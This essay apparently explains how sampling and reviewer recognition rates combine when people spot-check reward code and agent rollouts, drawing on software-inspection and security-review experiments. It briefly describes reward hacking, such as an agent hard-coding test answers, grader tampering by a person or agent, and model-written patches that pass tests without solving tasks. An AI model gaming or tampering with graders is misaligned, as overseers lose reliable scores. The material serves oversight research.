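# How often human reviewers miss flaws in reward code and agent rollouts

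## What is inspected and how sampling and recognition combine

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it to train AI agents, language models that run commands, edit files and operate other software over many steps. Software usually awards the score, so a mistake in that software can train the agent to do the wrong thing. Developers guard against such mistakes partly through spot checks, in which people read samples of the scoring code and of the records of what agents did, and report whatever looks wrong.

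A spot check can miss a flaw because no reviewer sees the flawed item or because a reviewer reads it and sees nothing wrong. Reading more items reduces the first kind of miss, and a manager can work out in advance how many hours that will take. More reading doesn't help with flaws that reviewers see but fail to recognize, and the rate of those misses is much harder to measure.

### Environments, graders and rollouts

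An *environment* consists of a task, the software it runs in and its grader, and is used to train an agent. The *grader*, or reward code, is the code, tests or judging prompt that determines how much reward an attempt earns. A *rollout* is the full record of one attempt: the agent's messages, commands and edits, and its final reward. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, lists transcript, trace and trajectory as other names for this record.

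Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI. In a typical case they describe, the environment holds a code repository at a commit where some tests fail, the agent has to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests. They also warn that the field has no settled vocabulary. Some people use "environment" to mean one container with one task, while others mean a simulated application, such as a spreadsheet program, that supports hundreds of tasks. The difference matters for inspection because tasks that share software can share a flaw.

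A much smaller task can show what a reviewer looks at. The prompt asks for a function `median(xs)` that returns the middle value of a list of numbers, or the mean of the two middle values when the list has an even length. A reasonable grader runs the function on a few lists and gives full reward if every check passes and none otherwise.

```python
def grade(median):
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
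    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
    assert median([7]) == 7
    return 1.0
```

Suppose the author of the grader had compared printed text instead of numbers:

```python
    assert str(median([3, 1, 2])) == "2"
```

One correct version of the function always averages the values at two positions in the sorted list, so it returns 2.0 here. The printed "2.0" fails the check, and correct work gets no reward, although the prompt didn't require a whole number. Experienced teams make this kind of mistake. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published computations, where a grader that required "96.124991…" marked "96.12" as wrong. A researcher found that fault, along with ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs and with a less restrictive set-up for the agent.

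A grader can also err in the generous direction:

```python
def grade(median):
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([5, 9, 7]) == 7
    return 1.0
```

Every line of this grader is correct, but both lists have an odd length, so a function that sorts the list and takes the element halfway along will pass. On the list 4, 1, 3, 2, that function returns 3, but the median is 2.5. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, names both errors. "Overly strict tests" enforce details the prompt never specified, and "low-coverage tests" check too little of the request, so incomplete work passes. A reviewer can point to the wrong line in an overly strict grader, but finds the gap in a low-coverage grader only by comparing the tests with the prompt and asking what they leave untested.

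Low-coverage tests are common in public coding tasks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write patches meant to pass a task's tests without solving the task, ran them, and compared their behaviour with that of the reference fix. For 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. The figure was 57.8% when a stronger model wrote the patches, so it depends on the model as well as the tests. A patch can also behave differently from the reference without being wrong. Of 873 rollouts that had served as training data for an open coding agent, 19.4% differed from the reference on a case the task described, and a language model that reviewed those differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. No person labelled any of the rollouts. One of the wrong fixes passed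 the tests even though it loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded.

The last kind of flaw starts with a decision. Someone opens the sound grader and changes the expected value for the four-element list:

```python
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3
```

The grader now rewards a function that returns the upper of the two middle values and rejects the correct function. Deliberately changing a grader to reward the wrong behaviour is *grader tampering*, whether a person or an agent does it. An engineer who miscalculated the median could have written the same line by mistake. The reviewer's score doesn't depend on which it was, because anyone who reports that the expected value is wrong has recognized the flaw, whatever they think caused it.

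Reviewers can also find these flaws in the rollouts. Under the low-coverage grader, a rollout might show the agent writing the sort-and-pick function, trying it on one odd-length list, submitting it and receiving full reward. A reviewer who works out what the function does with an even-length list will see that the reward was undeserved. If the agent had instead stored the answers for the lists in the tests, the rollout would show *reward hacking*, earning reward without doing the intended task.

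Real rollouts are far longer than this one. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which several agents work on a problem together and message one another. The mean duration of a rollout rose from 1.3 to 2.5 hours during that run. Nobody reads many rollouts of that length from end to end, so recognizing a flaw in one depends partly on whether the reviewer reaches the passage where it shows.

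The generous error deserves more of a reviewer's attention than its initial frequency suggests. An agent could learn nothing from random wrong verdicts, but a low-coverage or tampered grader errs in the same way every time, so an agent can learn to produce whatever triggers the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of training against faulty graders, draws this distinction, and its experiments indicate that the initial rate of systematic errors does not fully explain how training turns out. A reviewer who samples early rollouts may therefore see only a few instances of a flaw that later dominates.

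### Recognition rate, miss rate and false alarms

The *recognition rate*, written *r*, is the chance that a reviewer who inspects a flawed item identifies its flaw. The *miss rate* is 1 − *r*. Both rates cover only flawed items that were inspected, so a flawed item outside the sample does not count as a miss. A *false alarm* is a sound item that a reviewer reports as flawed.

Suppose a reviewer inspects 100 graders and reports flaws in 8. Those reports alone don't give a miss rate, because they don't include the flaws the reviewer missed. If a slower, more reliable method then finds that 16 of the 100 graders had flaws and that 6 of the 8 reports were right, the recognition rate is 6 in 16, or 37.5%, and the miss rate is 62.5%. The other 2 reports were false alarms on the 84 sound graders. The reviewer still gave the right verdict on 88 of the 100 graders. When most items are sound, overall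 accuracy can look good even if the recognition rate is poor.

Measuring a miss rate requires a set of items whose flaws are known independently of the reviewer's verdict. Medical diagnosticians need the same kind of set to measure a test's sensitivity, which is their term for its recognition rate. Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals*, explains that they either compare the test against a gold standard, such as tissue examination, or run experiments that fix which animals are infected. For reward code, the equivalents are rechecking the code with a stronger method after the review and planting flaws in known places.

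Builders of training environments already score automated checkers this way. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), on simulated websites for training agents, tested checkers on a set of audited defects and found that fixed rules had high precision but low recall, meaning that most of their reports were right but they missed many defects. The researchers also worried that their own verifier might make their results look better than they were, so they judged a fresh sample of 120 environments and 720 tasks using methods that had played no part in the repairs. In unrepaired environments, 12.4% of tasks had passed the verifier as feasible but were judged infeasible by both the outside analysis and the researchers' own reading. With the paper's method, the figure was 2.3%.

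Any set of known flaws is biased, however carefully it is built, because it contains only flaws that somebody found or thought to plant. The denominator of a recognition rate measured on that set leaves out flaws that escape every method, so the rate probably overstates how often reviewers would recognize them.

Trying to reduce false alarms can raise the miss rate. If reviewers report too many sound graders as flawed, the obvious remedy is to have a second person confirm each report before anyone edits the code, but that person may also reject correct reports. Veterinary surveillance uses the same remedy, and USDA APHIS, the animal health service of the US Department of Agriculture, warns that a testing protocol with almost no false positives loses sensitivity and that survey designers have to allow for the loss when they choose a sample size. If a reviewer recognizes 70% of flaws and the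 person who confirms reports upholds 70% of the correct ones, the process catches 49%. The relevant *r* therefore covers the whole process, from opening the file to accepting that it is broken.

### The chance of catching one flawed item, or one of many

Let *s*, the *sampling probability*, be the chance that reviewers choose a given flawed item for inspection. To catch the item they must choose it and then recognize its flaw, so the *effective detection probability* is

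P(caught) = s × r

Multiplying *s* by *r* does not require sampling and recognition to be independent, because *r* already refers only to inspected items. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, one of them flawed, and reviewers inspect a random 10%. If *r* = 0.5, the chance of catching the flaw is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Doubling the sample raises it to 10%, and so does replacing the reviewers with perfect ones. If *r* stays at 0.5, the chance cannot exceed 50%, even when reviewers inspect all 1,000 environments.

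The sampling probability *s* equals the share of all items that reviewers inspect only if the sample is random. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the 731 public tasks and sent the 286 that it flagged to human engineers. Broken tasks among those 286 had a sampling probability of 1, while any among the other 445 had a sampling probability of 0, however skilled the engineers were. A good filter moves *s* towards 1 for flawed items while people read well under half of the collection, but each flawed item that the filter misses lowers *s*.

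With several flawed items, the useful quantity is often the chance of catching at least one, since a single discovery can start a search for the rest. Let there be *D* flawed items, and let reviewers sample and recognize each one independently of the others. Any one of them escapes with probability 1 − sr. All of them escape with that probability multiplied by itself *D* times, which leaves

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − sr)^D

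Suppose twenty of the 1,000 environments each contain a different flaw, and reviewers still inspect 10% of the environments and recognize half of the flaws they see. The chance that they miss all twenty is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%, so they have about a 64% chance of catching at least one. A perfect reviewer would have about an 88% chance. Reviewers who recognize half of the flaws would have to inspect 200 environments instead of 100 to match that. To reach 95%, a perfect reviewer would have to inspect about 140 environments and the imperfect one about 280. As long as the flaws are independent and plenty of environments remain unread, reviewers can make up for a lower recognition rate by inspecting more environments.

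The 64% is only the chance of catching at least one flawed item. On average, the reviewers catch D × s × r flawed items, which here is one out of twenty. The other nineteen stay in training unless someone follows up on the one they caught.

The formula matters most when flaws are rare. If flaws were as common in a collection of 1,000 as in the benchmark tasks in Rajan's weaker attack, about 224 would accept wrong patches, and even this small sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, and 11 on average. A team with a poor recognition rate would then still see that it had a problem, but would underestimate its size by half.

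### Fixed samples and the precedent of animal disease

The formula treats each environment as though a separate toss of a weighted coin decided whether to inspect it. Most teams instead settle on a number, say exactly 100 of the 1,000, and never pick the same environment twice. The draws then depend slightly on one another, because a flawed environment that takes one of the 100 places leaves fewer for the others. For *N* items, *D* of them flawed, and a sample of *n*, the exact chance is

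P(at least one caught) = 1 − Σ [C(D, y) × C(N − D, n − y) / C(N, n)] × (1 − r)^y

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The part in square brackets is the hypergeometric probability that exactly *y* flawed items fall into the sample. The factor after it is the chance that the reviewer misses all *y*, and the sum runs over every possible *y*. For the 1,000 environments, the exact figures are 64.3% for the imperfect reviewer and 88.1% for the perfect one, while the shorter formula gives 64.2% and 87.8%. With one flawed item, the two formulas give the same result.

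Veterinary scientists have worked out how sampling and test error combine when checking herds for disease. A country that wants to export animals may have to show that they are free of a disease, but it can rarely test every animal or rely on a perfect test. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, observed that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and that these assumptions almost never hold. Their formula accounts for herd size, false positives and false negatives, and is still used. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* applies it to wild grazers in the Netherlands.

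Reward code corresponds closely to this case, with the collection of environments as the herd, a flawed environment as an infected animal, and the recognition rate as the sensitivity of the test. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the chance of detecting at least one infected animal as 1 − (1 − sensitivity × n/N)^d, which is the formula above with n/N in place of *s*. Sergeant presents it as an approximation to the hypergeometric result, for sampling without replacement or for samples that are large relative to the population. It assumes no false positives, which is harmless if someone checks each report properly and the checking is already part of *r*. If false positives remain, the method of Cameron and Baldock, described in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, sets a cut-off number of positive results, and a survey supports the claim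 of low prevalence if it finds no more than that number.

In Brunner's example, three salamanders in a consignment of 100 carry a fungus, and a skin swab detects an infected animal 80% of the time. Inspectors must swab 79 animals to have a 95% chance of at least one positive result. With a perfect swab, the same formula gives 63. Both numbers are high because the infection is rare and the consignment is small. A team worried about two or three bad graders in a modest collection is in the same situation. Correcting for a finite population usually changes the sample size less than correcting for an imperfect test. In an official European example, from *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, it lowers the required sample from 332 to 313. The same document recommends using the larger number when the population size is unknown.

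A single figure for a test's sensitivity leaves out differences in how detectable infections are. Brunner points out that an animal with a light infection sheds little of what the test reacts to, and swabs often miss it. Flaws in graders also vary in how easy they are to detect. Suppose that ten of the twenty flawed environments have blatant flaws that every reviewer sees and the other ten have flaws that no reviewer sees. The average recognition rate is still one half, and the chance of catching at least one flaw is 65%, marginally higher than before, but no sample would reveal the ten that reviewers can't see. An average *r* can therefore predict quite well whether a review will find something without showing that reviewers always miss one class of flaw.

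### One flaw in many copies

So far the twenty flaws have been different, so a reviewer who missed one had a fresh chance with the next. But flaws in different environments can share a cause. Builders reuse grading functions, and Barber and Denain describe simulated applications that each serve hundreds of tasks, where a fault in the shared software could affect them all. Anthropic mentions a case from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, in which the same mistake appeared in several benchmark tasks. Agents were told to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so agents that followed the instructions were penalised. The guide also notes that repeated attempts at tasks are not independent when several fail because of the same limitation in the environment.

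Let all twenty flawed environments now carry the same flaw, and let the reviewer be someone who either can see it or cannot. A reviewer who can see it will recognize any copy. One who cannot will pass every copy, however many turn up. The recognition rate of one half now means an even chance that the reviewer is of the kind who sees this flaw, and that chance comes up once for the whole batch instead of once for each item. The calculation changes to

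P(at least one caught) = r × [1 − (1 − s)^D]

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one copy falls into the sample, about 88%. Half of that gives a 44% chance of catching the flaw, down from a 64% chance of catching at least one of twenty different flaws. The average number of flawed environments caught is still one, but there is now an even chance of catching two on average and an even chance of catching none. In the second case, the team can't tell the collection from a clean one.

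More sampling hardly helps, because the sample of 100 already includes a copy nearly nine times in ten. Reading all 1,000 environments raises the chance of catching the flaw from 44% to the maximum of 50%, which is *r*. Cases between the extremes are easy to compute if each distinct flaw appears in the same number of copies. The figures below keep *r* at one half.

| How twenty flawed environments arise | 10% sampled | 30% sampled | All inspected |
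|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty different flaws, one copy each | 64% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Four different flaws, five copies each | 60% | 88% | 94% |
| One flaw, twenty copies | 44% | 50% | 50% |

At a 10% sample, the three arrangements are within twenty points of one another, and a team could easily mistake one for another. The differences widen as the sample grows. Reading more makes detection nearly certain when the flaws differ, but it raises the chance of detection by only six points when a single flaw is copied. In that case, an extra reviewer helps only by seeing what colleagues cannot.

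The all-or-nothing reviewer is a simplification, because someone who overlooks a wrong line in one grader may notice it in the third, either because the repetition looks odd or because the third task makes the consequence plainer. The true figure for a copied flaw is then between the bottom row and the top one. It is closer to the bottom row when the reviewer misses the flaw because of a gap in knowledge. For example, a reviewer who believes that the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 is 3 will approve a line that makes this mistake in every environment where it occurs.

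## Inspection experiments with ordinary defects

Software engineers measured how well people find mistakes in code decades before anyone trained agents against graders. They mostly studied *software inspection*, in which a small group reads a program, design or specification to find its defects. The defects in these studies are accidental, and the readers know there are some to find, so the task is easier than finding a rare or disguised flaw.

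### From private reading to a list of defects

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes an inspection as three steps. In preparation, each reviewer reads the code alone and writes down suspected defects. In collection, the reviewers meet and agree on a list of defects. One of them, the reader, paraphrases the code a few lines at a time, and the others raise any issues they noticed during preparation or notice during the meeting. In repair, the code's author fixes the defects on the list.

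The procedure goes back to Michael Fagan of IBM, whose *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) also reported the best-known figure in its favour. In one of his industrial examples, a business program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors. The true miss rate could be higher than the 18% this implies, because the total included only errors that somebody had found, whether in inspections, testing or use. If there were 100 known errors, of which inspectors found 82, and another 40 that never came to light, the inspectors would have found 82 of 140, or 59%.

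Porter and colleagues met the same difficulty in scoring inspections on a live project. They could count defects per thousand lines, but that works only if all code starts out equally faulty. They could also track the code through testing and customer use, but the results would come long after the project ended, some defects would still be undiscovered, and it would be hard to tell an old mistake from a change the customer had since requested.

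Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using material whose defects the researchers listed beforehand. The score is the share of listed defects that a reviewer or team reports. This is the recognition rate *r*, counted per defect because one program usually has several. The score still depends on the quality of the list. In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, a 1995 draft, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues used a 24-page specification for a water-level monitor, with 42 known faults, and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control, with 26. They found these faults by reading the specifications rather than planting them, so the list could omit faults they had overlooked.

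### Reading code against running it

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) reports the most cited experiment on whether people find more faults by reading a program or by running it. The participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and its contractor Computer Sciences Corporation, who averaged ten years' experience, and 42 advanced students. They worked with four small programs containing 34 faults in total. The original programmers had made all the faults in two of the programs, and the other two had a mixture of original and planted faults. Each participant worked on three of the programs, each on a different day and with a different technique.

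Code readers worked by *stepwise abstraction*. They identified the smallest self-contained pieces of the program, wrote down what each piece did, combined those descriptions into one for the whole program, and compared it with the specification. Functional testers chose inputs based on the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong output. Structural testers chose inputs that would execute every statement, and saw the specification only after they had finished running the program.

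Stepwise abstraction is easy to apply to reward code. The two lines of the low-coverage `median` grader check that the function returns 2 for one list of three numbers and 7 for another. Together they give full reward to any function that gets those two lists right, but the prompt requires a function that handles every list. A reviewer who writes down what the grader rewards and what the prompt requires can see the gap.

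Among the professionals, readers found a larger share of a program's faults than testers did, beating the average of the two testing techniques by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 22). Functional testers found 11 points more than structural testers, which puts readers about 10 points ahead of functional testers and about 22 ahead of structural testers. The readers had no comments in the code to help them, and most of the professionals had more practice in functional testing. The students' results were less clear. In one group, readers and functional testers did equally well and both beat structural testers. In the other group, of only 13 students, Basili and Selby found no difference between the techniques.

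A tester can miss a fault because no test triggers it or because the tester overlooks the wrong output. A reader has every fault in view, so all of a reader's misses are failures of recognition. Readers also found more interface faults, such as a wrong argument passed to a procedure, while functional testers found more control faults, which send the program down the wrong branch. This is a reason to read a grader's code and also run it on some solutions that should fail.

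The professionals found the largest share of faults in a set of list-handling routines and the smallest in a program that maintained a bibliographic database. Individual participants also varied a great deal, so the experiment doesn't give a single recognition rate that developers could reuse. When asked what share of the faults they had found, readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least accurate. This is mildly encouraging for teams that ask reviewers how thorough they have been, but the readers' estimates may still have been too inaccurate to rely on.

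All of the participants were looking for faults in programs that had at least six. Part of the students' course grade depended on the work, and the professionals wanted to improve their own testing, so both groups had reason to keep looking if a first pass found nothing. A reviewer checking the fortieth grader of the week has less reason to keep looking if the previous thirty-nine were sound. In routine spot checks, *r* could therefore well be lower than in a laboratory with the same people and code.

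### Checklists and other ways of reading

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested whether a better reading plan helps reviewers find faults. They had 48 graduate students, in teams of three, look for faults in requirements specifications. Some students had no prescribed method, some had a checklist, and some had a *scenario*, a set of instructions for finding one class of fault. The students with scenarios found more faults than the others. A checklist gave no advantage over having no method.

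Later experiments didn't settle the matter. In *Analysis of Inspection Technique Performance*, Dieste, Fernández and colleagues collected 48 experiments on reading techniques and could combine 35 of them. Nearly every comparison was too uncertain to show which technique was better. The exception came from three experiments on design documents, in which people with a checklist found about two-thirds as many defects as people who worked through a ranked list of what users would do with the product. Checklists may help so little because they contain questions but no instructions for finding the answers. A reviewer of reward code could imitate the more successful method by starting from what a correct solution has to do and asking, for each requirement, which test would fail if the solution didn't meet it, though none of the experiments tried this on graders.

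The review's evidence is also narrow, since 45 of the 48 experiments used students and only three used professionals. Experience may change which instructions work. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, noted that inspectors using the same technique still perform very differently. The earlier data he examined showed signs that detailed instructions helped inexperienced inspectors but reduced the number of defects that experienced ones found. A method that raises *r* among students could therefore lower it among senior engineers.

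### The field experiment at Lucent

The experiment by Porter and colleagues is unusual because the participants were professionals inspecting code their company meant to use. Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment, was building a compiler for the developers of one of its switching systems. Over 18 months, a pool of 11 experienced developers carried out 88 inspections, with six others helping occasionally. Most knew C better than C++, the language the team was using to write the compiler.

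When a piece of code was ready, typically about 300 lines, a researcher who worked alongside the developers randomly chose the reviewers, the team size and the number of teams. Each team had one, two or four reviewers plus the code's author. Either one team inspected the code or two did so separately, in which case the author sometimes had to repair the defects found by the first team before the second met. Reviewers had no checklists. The experiment set no time limit, but the organisation generally kept to 300 lines in at most two hours. The researcher attended 125 of the 130 meetings to make sure that nobody claimed to have found a defect before the meeting if it had first come up in the discussion.

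Single reviewers found fewer defects than teams, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs was no better than using one team of four. Repairs between the two sessions did not reliably help, and with pairs they doubled the time before an inspection was complete. After the first few months, the researchers stopped using single reviewers, who were finding too little, and stopped the repairs, which took too much time. That left small numbers to compare, including 7 inspections by one reviewer, 26 by one pair and 13 by one team of four. Results varied widely within each arrangement, so a moderate benefit from four reviewers could have gone unnoticed.

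Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, reanalyzed the same 88 inspections to find out why the number of defects found varied. Their statistical model started with team size, sessions, repairs, project phase, author, part of the compiler, code length and the presence of each reviewer. They left out preparation time and meeting length because finding more defects can make both longer. The final model kept only the part of the compiler, the code length and whether two particular reviewers, B and F, had taken part. It explained about half of the variation. Reviewers, authors and code together accounted for much more of the variation than the way the inspection was arranged.

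The effect of the reviewers is the more convincing part of that result because the researchers drew the teams at random. The effects of author and code are harder to separate. One author wrote 17 of the 19 pieces of code for the symbol table, the part where inspectors found the fewest defects. That author may have written cleaner code, the symbol table may have been easier to program, or its defects may have been harder to see. Likewise, when any review of graders finds few defects, the graders may be good or *r* may be low.

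Reviewers also differed in what they reported. Two of the eleven raised few issues. Two others raised many, most of which were rejected at the meeting, and another two mainly reported style and maintenance issues. Across all 233 individual reports, only 13% of the issues were true defects, mistakes that would make the program run incorrectly. About half were false positives, and the rest concerned style and maintenance. The number of issues a reviewer raised was a poor guide to their recognition rate.

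### What the meeting adds

Fagan based his procedure on the assumption that a team finds most defects together, at the meeting. Researchers test this with the *meeting gain*, the share of an inspection's defects that nobody had noted before the meeting. Lawrence Votta measured gains of about 5% in design inspections at AT&T, and Watts Humphrey gave a figure of about 25%. Porter, Votta and colleagues later measured 30% at Lucent. In an inspection that finds 20 defects, a 5% gain is one defect first noted at the meeting, and a 25% gain is five.

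Some of the disagreement may arise because Votta studied design inspections and the later experiment used code. Design inspections usually involve more reviewers, who together find more defects before they meet. These reviewers may also prepare more carefully, because a mistake in a design does more damage.

Reviewers also prepare in different ways. McCarthy and colleagues surveyed developers at AT&T and found that some read the code to find defects, which they then reported at the meeting, while others read only to become familiar with the code and looked for defects at the meeting. An inspection made up of developers who prepare the second way will show a large gain even if they would have found the same defects alone. High gains did recur in inspections that included particular developers, even when their teams changed.

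A meeting also gives everyone a second look at the code, which may matter more than the conversation. The researchers had notes to check this for 40% of the inspections, and in those, only 30% of the defects first raised at the meeting came up during or just after a visible discussion. The check is crude because a remark early in a meeting can help someone an hour later. To separate the two effects, McCarthy and colleagues designed an experiment in which some teams meet after reading and others spend the same time, up to 2.5 hours, reading alone again. After a first run with 21 students, they judged that they had too little data to draw conclusions.

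Meetings can lose defects as well. Students in the experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili noted some faults in preparation that never reached the team's list, and these losses cancelled the gains. At Lucent, teams discarded about 26% of the issues that individuals brought to meetings, and teams of four discarded more than pairs did. Most of the discarded issues were presumably wrong, but Porter and colleagues suspected that larger teams were also discarding some true defects, which would help explain why four reviewers did no better than two.

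### What a second or third reviewer adds

Let *k* reviewers read the same flawed item without consulting one another, and let each recognize its flaw with probability *r*. All of them miss it with probability (1 − r)^k, so

P(at least one reviewer recognizes the flaw) = 1 − (1 − r)^k

With *r* = 0.5, one reviewer finds half of the flaws, two find 75% and three find 87.5%. Each added reviewer finds fewer new flaws, but on these figures a team of seven would miss less than 1% of them.

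That calculation assumes all flaws are equally hard to see. Suppose half of them are easy, with *r* = 0.9, and half are hard, with *r* = 0.1. One reviewer still finds half of all flaws on average. Three reviewers find 99.9% of the easy flaws and 27.1% of the hard ones, or about 64% overall. When flaws differ in difficulty, putting the average *r* into the formula overestimates the share of flaws found. The correct method is to apply the formula to each flaw and average the results.

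| Reviewers | Every flaw has *r* = 0.5 | Half have *r* = 0.9, half *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

The extra reviewers add so little because nine in ten of the flaws that the first reviewer misses are hard ones. A second reviewer, who would find half of the flaws in a fresh collection, finds only 18% of the flaws the first one missed, and a third finds 11% of what then remains. It would take 14 reviewers to find the 87.5% of flaws that three find when all flaws are equally visible. A team that measured *r* with single reviewers and used the simple formula to plan for three would expect to miss one flaw in eight but would miss more than one in three.

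Testing either calculation directly would require a count of the defects that no participant found, which a live project can't supply. The Lucent experiment does show how many defects a whole team missed and another team then found. In 15 inspections, two pairs read the same code separately, with no repairs in between. Porter and colleagues report that the two pairs usually found about the same number of defects, and in the original analysis there was practically no overlap between their lists. Each pair had therefore found only about half of the defects on the two lists combined, even after private reading and a meeting. Defects that both pairs missed would lower that share further. For this code and these reviewers, a pair's miss rate was probably 50% or more, far above the 18% that Fagan's figure suggests.

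The inspections with repairs support the same conclusion, though there were very few. In four cases, a second pair read the code after the author had fixed everything the first pair reported, so nearly all the defects it found were ones the first pair had missed. The second pair did not generally find fewer defects than the first, although in the five cases with single reviewers, the second reviewer usually did.

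Overlap between individual reviewers was just as rare. In at least half of the inspections by one pair or one team of four, no two reviewers noted the same defect in preparation. If two reviewers each find half of all flaws, and every flaw is equally visible, a third of the flaws that either finds should appear on both lists. With the mixture of easy and hard flaws, the share should be about 70%, because both reviewers find nearly all the easy ones. Neither prediction fits the Lucent data. An *r* of 0.1 for every flaw fits better, with a predicted overlap of about 5%. A piece of code yielded only about four defects, so some pairs of lists would have nothing in common just by chance. Even so, the inspectors don't seem to have kept finding the same obvious mistakes.

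A low *r* is also hard to reconcile with the results, because four reviewers who each found a tenth of the defects should together have found nearly twice as many as two, but they found no more. Porter and colleagues compared the teams at each stage. During preparation, individual members of four-person teams found as many defects as members of pairs, and their findings overlapped no more. Meetings added about the same number of defects for both team sizes. The difference Porter and colleagues identified was that teams of four discarded more issues, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of those were true defects. The extra reviewers may have recognized more defects that were then lost in the meetings.

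Porter and colleagues suggest that reviewers of the same code may also have missed different defects because they were looking for different things. Such differences can help a pair find more flaws. Suppose one reviewer has *r* = 0.9 for the first half of the flaws and 0.1 for the second half, and a colleague has the opposite strengths. Each finds half of the flaws alone, but together they find 91%, compared with 59% for two reviewers who find the same half easy. The pairs at Lucent can't have come close to 91%, because a second pair would then have found mostly the same defects as the first.

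## How often code reviewers miss security flaws

The inspectors at Lucent and the programmers from NASA were looking for ordinary defects, which make a program go wrong in normal use. A program with a security flaw, or *vulnerability*, can work for every ordinary user and do harm only when someone supplies an input the programmer never considered. A low-coverage grader likewise fails only on a wrong solution its author didn't think of. Studies of security review are therefore a closer guide to reward code than the older inspection experiments, though the reviewers in them were still reading other kinds of software.

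### Thirty hired reviewers and seven known flaws

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. None of them found all seven of its known vulnerabilities, according to *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017). The vulnerabilities were of three types. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. SQL injection lets an attacker type text that the application passes to its database as part of a command.

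That result puts only a loose upper limit on the recognition rate. If every reviewer recognized each flaw independently with probability *r*, a reviewer would find all seven with probability r^7. At *r* = 0.9 that is 48%, and at least one reviewer in a group of thirty would almost certainly find all seven. At *r* = 0.7 it is about 8%, and the chance that nobody in thirty finds all seven is also about 8%. Rates well above 70% are therefore hard to reconcile with the result if all seven flaws were equally visible. But if nobody could see one of the flaws, nobody would have found all seven, even if every reviewer found the other six and the average recognition rate was 86%.

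More experienced reviewers were not reliably more accurate or more effective. With only 30 reviewers, a correlation weaker than about 0.36 would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience. It did find that reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, with a correlation of 0.39.

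Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a suspicion. Someone who reports everything that looks odd will find more flaws and raise more false alarms than someone who waits to be sure, even if both notice the same things. A manager who keeps the reviewers with the fewest false alarms could end up with those who miss the most flaws. The relationship is loose, however, since a correlation of 0.39 means that differences in false reports account for about 15% of the variation in real finds.

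### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on what reviewers miss when nobody has mentioned security. The researchers recruited 146 people through web forums, social media and professional contacts, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. They told participants only that the research was about improving code review. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program, which let employees buy extra vacation days. The researchers had planted one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random, in each participant's copy.

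In one version, the program built a database query by pasting in an employee number exactly as the user had typed it, a textbook opening for SQL injection. In the other version, the program worked out the price of the vacation days without checking that the number of days was positive. Rewritten in Python, the function looks like this:

```python
def cost_of_vacation_days(days, employee_level):
    return days * price_multiplier(employee_level) * 10
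```

In the vacation function, an employee who orders minus five days gets a credit instead of a bill. This flaw and SQL injection both arise because the program uses input without validating it, and the same kind of check would fix either one. But SQL injection is a well-known attack, whereas a reviewer of the vacation function has to realize unaided that a dishonest employee could enter a negative number.

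In the first review, 28 of the 80 people who saw the SQL injection missed it (35%), and 52 of the 66 who saw the negative-number flaw missed it (79%). The detection rate for SQL injection was about three times as high, at 65% compared with 21%. The paper describes developers as seven times more likely to detect SQL injection, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Carelessness doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions to check that people were making an effort. In the group with the negative-number flaw, 56% found the bug, compared with 49% in the other group. Finding the bug was not significantly related to finding the vulnerability.

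The participants next answered questions about their security knowledge and read a definition of a vulnerability. The researchers then told them that the code they had reviewed contained one, without saying what kind it was or where. Anyone who had missed it could look again.

| | SQL injection (80 people) | Negative number (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it before the warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
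| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

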